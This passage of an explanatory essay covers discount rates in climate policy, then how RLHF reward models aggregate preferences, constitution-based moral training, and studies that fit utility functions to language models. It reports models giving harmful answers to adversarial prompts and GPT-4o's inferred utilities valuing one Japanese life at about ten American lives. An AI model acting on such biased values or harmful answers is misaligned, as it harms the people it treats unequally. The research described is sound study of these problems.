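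The investment argument holds if someone actually invests the $100 and leaves the proceeds to the people who suffer the harm. If we would otherwise spend the money on holidays, they get nothing. Market returns also reflect what living people want for themselves and their heirs, since future people can't take part in today's markets. Even if we accept the market's r, it doesn't determine δ. With growth of 2%, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 also produce a rate of 5.5%. So someone can reject all pure time preference and still match the market, but only by caring a great deal about the difference between rich and poor.

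Stern's values have awkward implications too. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that in a simple model where investments return 4% a year, Stern's values would require the present generation to save 97.5% of its income. Hardly anyone thinks we should save that much. Raising η reduces the required saving, but it also raises the discount rate, which weakens the case for early action. Dasgupta's objection tests Stern's values against a considered judgment about how much sacrifice is reasonable, which is closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium than to measurement.

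If a government cannot decide between rates of 1.4% and 5.5%, and each has a 50% chance of being correct, the expected value of the $1,000 harm is the average of $249 and $5, or $127. This corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. Averaging the rates themselves gives 3.45%, which values the harm at only $34. The economist Martin Weitzman used expected values in this way to argue for discount rates that fall over time. His argument is straightforward when people are uncertain about future growth or returns. It is more doubtful when they disagree about δ, because the 50% is then the probability that a moral view is correct, and someone who thinks δ is a matter of choice may think there is no correct view to assign a probability to.

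### What governments have used

In 2003 the British Treasury used the Ramsey rule to set a standard discount rate of 3.5% (δ = 1.5%, η = 1, growth = 2%), with rates that fall over time for effects more than 30 years away. On that schedule, $1,000 of harm in 100 years counts as about $51 today.

American guidance has relied more on market returns. In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to use discount rates of 3%, based on the return on government bonds, and 7%, based on the return on private capital. It also let them try a lower rate when a policy affected future generations. In November 2023 the office replaced both rates with a standard rate of 2%, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to go back to the 2003 guidance. At 2%, $1,000 of harm a century from now counts as $138 today, compared with $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%.

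Economists disagree less about the discount rate than Stern and Nordhaus did. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting for a 2018 paper. The median recommendation was 2%, and over 90% of the experts found some rate between 1% and 3% acceptable. That agreement is useful to a government that has to choose a rate, but the experts reached it from different views about ethics and markets, and many did not rely on the simple Ramsey rule.

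### How a reward model combines preferences

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are shown pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer in each pair. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The usual fitting method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

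P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) ÷ (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

The developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. This method makes sense if everyone has roughly the same preferences and sometimes makes mistakes. The meaning of the scores is less clear when people want different things.

Suppose 60 people prefer A by 1 unit of well-being and 40 people prefer B by 10. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model's best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But choosing A gains 60 × 1 = 60 units of well-being for the people who prefer it, while choosing B gains 40 × 10 = 400 for those who prefer B. The scores would be the same if the 40 people preferred B by 1,000 units.

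Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with any number of answers, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it would beat each of the others. Their example was a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model therefore learns to favor answers that leave the grants out, although the information would help the minority a great deal and bother the majority very little.

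They also proved that when people's preferences differ for reasons the data do not record, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. The problem is therefore not just a fault in the fitting method. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility in some cases, such as when the disagreement about every answer follows the same normal distribution.

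Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, but people might exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A utilitarian would have to accept that risk in principle, and could only reply that most claims of extreme preference are false or that such preferences are bad for other people.

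A single score can also hide a conflict between two values. In one dataset, people compared pairs of answers, judging half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one. When they compared answers by the low end of the range, the harmful answer scored higher only 13% of the time, and the model was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. Keeping a record of the disagreement was useful here, much as keeping a separate account for promises lets Ana see what she would be giving up.

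### Average utility as a benchmark

The 60–40 example assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. But someone who hardly cares may pick either one, so inconsistent choices give some information about how strongly people feel. Suppose a person who prefers an answer by d units picks it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). The 60 people pick A about 73% of the time, while the 40 almost always pick B. A wins about 0.6 × 0.73 = 44% of the comparisons, so the reward model now ranks B higher, as the sum does. But if a difference of 1 unit affected people's choices as much as 10 units did before, the 60 would almost always pick A, and A would win again.

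Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this kind of model to ask how much average utility a training method can lose. They describe ordinary RLHF as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" user who stands in for everybody. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how closely people's choices follow them.

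Their main result is that some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

When β is 10, this is about 5, so even the best method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable average. The proof uses a small group who care intensely about one answer and a large group who slightly prefer all the others. With the right group sizes, every answer wins half of its comparisons, and nothing in the data shows which one the small group cares about.

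Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. Ordinary RLHF can do far worse. When developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much today's chatbots lose.

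The benchmark is openly utilitarian. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement and note that economists know it as utilitarian social welfare. The benchmark also assumes that 0.5 for one user equals 0.5 for another, which no set of comparisons can establish. Someone who wanted to protect the worst-off user could define distortion by the lowest utility instead, and might then prefer a different training method. The theorems show how far each method falls short of a standard the researchers chose, and their validity doesn't depend on whether that standard is the right one.

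### Training a model on a written framework

Developers can also write the standard down. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions" of ten articles each. One set out consequentialism, one a Kantian form of deontology and one virtue ethics, while the fourth required the model to serve human authority.

The researchers started with a small language model that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse dangerous requests. A much larger model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its answers to such requests according to one constitution. The researchers then trained the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They repeated this process for each constitution. All four versions of one answer refused to help ruin a co-worker's reputation, but the consequentialist version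 cited the damage to the co-worker and the team, while the deontological version cited the co-worker's dignity and rights.

Afterwards, the researchers asked each model whether it would say various things, such as that it should maximise the happiness of as many people as possible. Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the moral theory in question. The results for two of the constitutions were:

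| | Before this training | Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with utilitarianism | 61% | 82% | 16% |
| Agrees with deontology | 63% | 13% | 63% |
| Agrees with virtue ethics | 93% | 72% | 80% |
| Gives harmful answers to dangerous requests | 92% | 8% | 6% |

The training examples did not include questions like these, so the model had generalized from refusing requests on consequentialist grounds to endorsing utilitarian statements. The effect was similar when all the dangerous requests in the training data were about harassment. In that case, the consequentialist model agreed with utilitarianism 84% of the time, and the deontological model agreed with deontology 96% of the time.

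Endorsing a theory is easier than applying it, however, and the researchers did not test whether the consequentialist model would choose the larger total in a case like Ana's. Its constitution doesn't require that choice. Article IV allows total or average welfare, extra weight for the worse off, concern for equality, or comparing whole outcomes without adding up their parts. A model could follow the constitution and still tell Ana to keep her promise because Ben would otherwise end up with only 2.

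Del Pinal and colleagues treat the choice of moral theory as a tactical decision, which developers should base on how safely and predictably the trained model behaves in new situations. This is a practical reason for adopting a standard, like the ones Goodin and Greene gave, but it does not clearly favour consequentialism. Of the four models, the virtue-ethics model was the safest after general training, with 4% harmful answers, while the consequentialist model was the safest when the training covered only harassment. The training's success is not evidence for any of the theories, since the same procedure worked about as well for Kant's ethics as for its main rival.

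### Looking for a moral theory in a model's reasoning

Other researchers have looked for moral theories in models that nobody had deliberately trained on one. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. They sorted the models' reasons into 16 types, such as "save the most lives", which they counted as consequentialist, and "save the vulnerable", which they counted as deontological.

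Models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before choosing, and mostly consequentialist ones when they chose first and explained afterwards. Their reasons were also more deontological when the groups at stake were the same size, and more consequentialist when one was larger. This contrast was greater in more capable models.

It is hard to tell from these results whether a model is a utilitarian or a deontologist. A utilitarian has no reason to change theories when the two groups are the same size, though numbers may matter less to the choice. Classifying the responses by theory is also debatable, because someone who judges only by outcomes but gives extra weight to the badly off would also save the vulnerable.

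*MOREBENCH* (2025) includes a test of whether models can reason within a given moral theory. Philosophers wrote marking criteria for 150 cases, 30 for each of five theories. The models favoured Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's deontology, which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of common training methods. These two theories are opposed, so the result fits an explanation based on the models' training and supports neither theory.

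### Utilities inferred from choices

A utility function can also summarise the choices a model makes. That summary differs from a standard that designers select for the model, such as a constitution, and from a claim that the standard is true, but in discussions of AI, "utility" can suggest all three.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred utility functions for 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the formula

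P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its possible outcomes, and more capable models also came closer to this. The researchers concluded from results like these that the models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

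Some of the values were disturbing. By comparing outcomes that involved different numbers of people, the researchers calculated that in GPT-4o's utilities, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. A utilitarian would count the two lives equally. Sum-ranking would also add up the lives saved, whereas the utility of saving N people rose roughly with the logarithm of N, so going from 10 lives to 100 added only about as much as going from 1 to 10. A model's choices can fit a utility function very well without being utilitarian because, as already explained, other theories can also be represented as rankings.

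Several later studies question how much the fitted utilities tell us about a model:

- Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes survived, but exchange rates between outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or about four for one.
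- Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models responded sensibly when an option improved. If a model prefers a furnished apartment to a horse, it should not switch to the horse when the apartment gets better. They made seven versions of each of 100 options, from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4's preference for the option never fell as the option improved in only 41% of these comparisons, or 59% when the model reasoned first. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure.
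- Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted about 94% of choices they had held back for testing. They then told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of work was the best. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for one it had ranked low only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time, so they had room to improve.

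These findings are compatible with the good fit Mazeika and colleagues reported, because a summary that is accurate for one kind of question can still be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. The setting in which researchers collect the choices may matter a good deal. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that utilities estimated from choices with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

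Similar problems arise when a model estimates what a person wants. Suppose it estimates that Ben would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a mug. To be consistent, it should also estimate that he would pay $20 to exchange the mug for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An AI assistant that maximised a function fitted to those answers could calculate correctly with numbers that do not represent anybody's preferences.

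Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace the values they had found. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members drawn from US census data, and trained a small model to share the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. The original 73% was a measured fact about the model, but the researchers chose the assembly as the standard, arguing that real assemblies represent the population and tend to reach balanced decisions. Someone who put more trust in a utilitarian calculation could have trained the model on that instead, and higher agreement after training would not show which standard was better.
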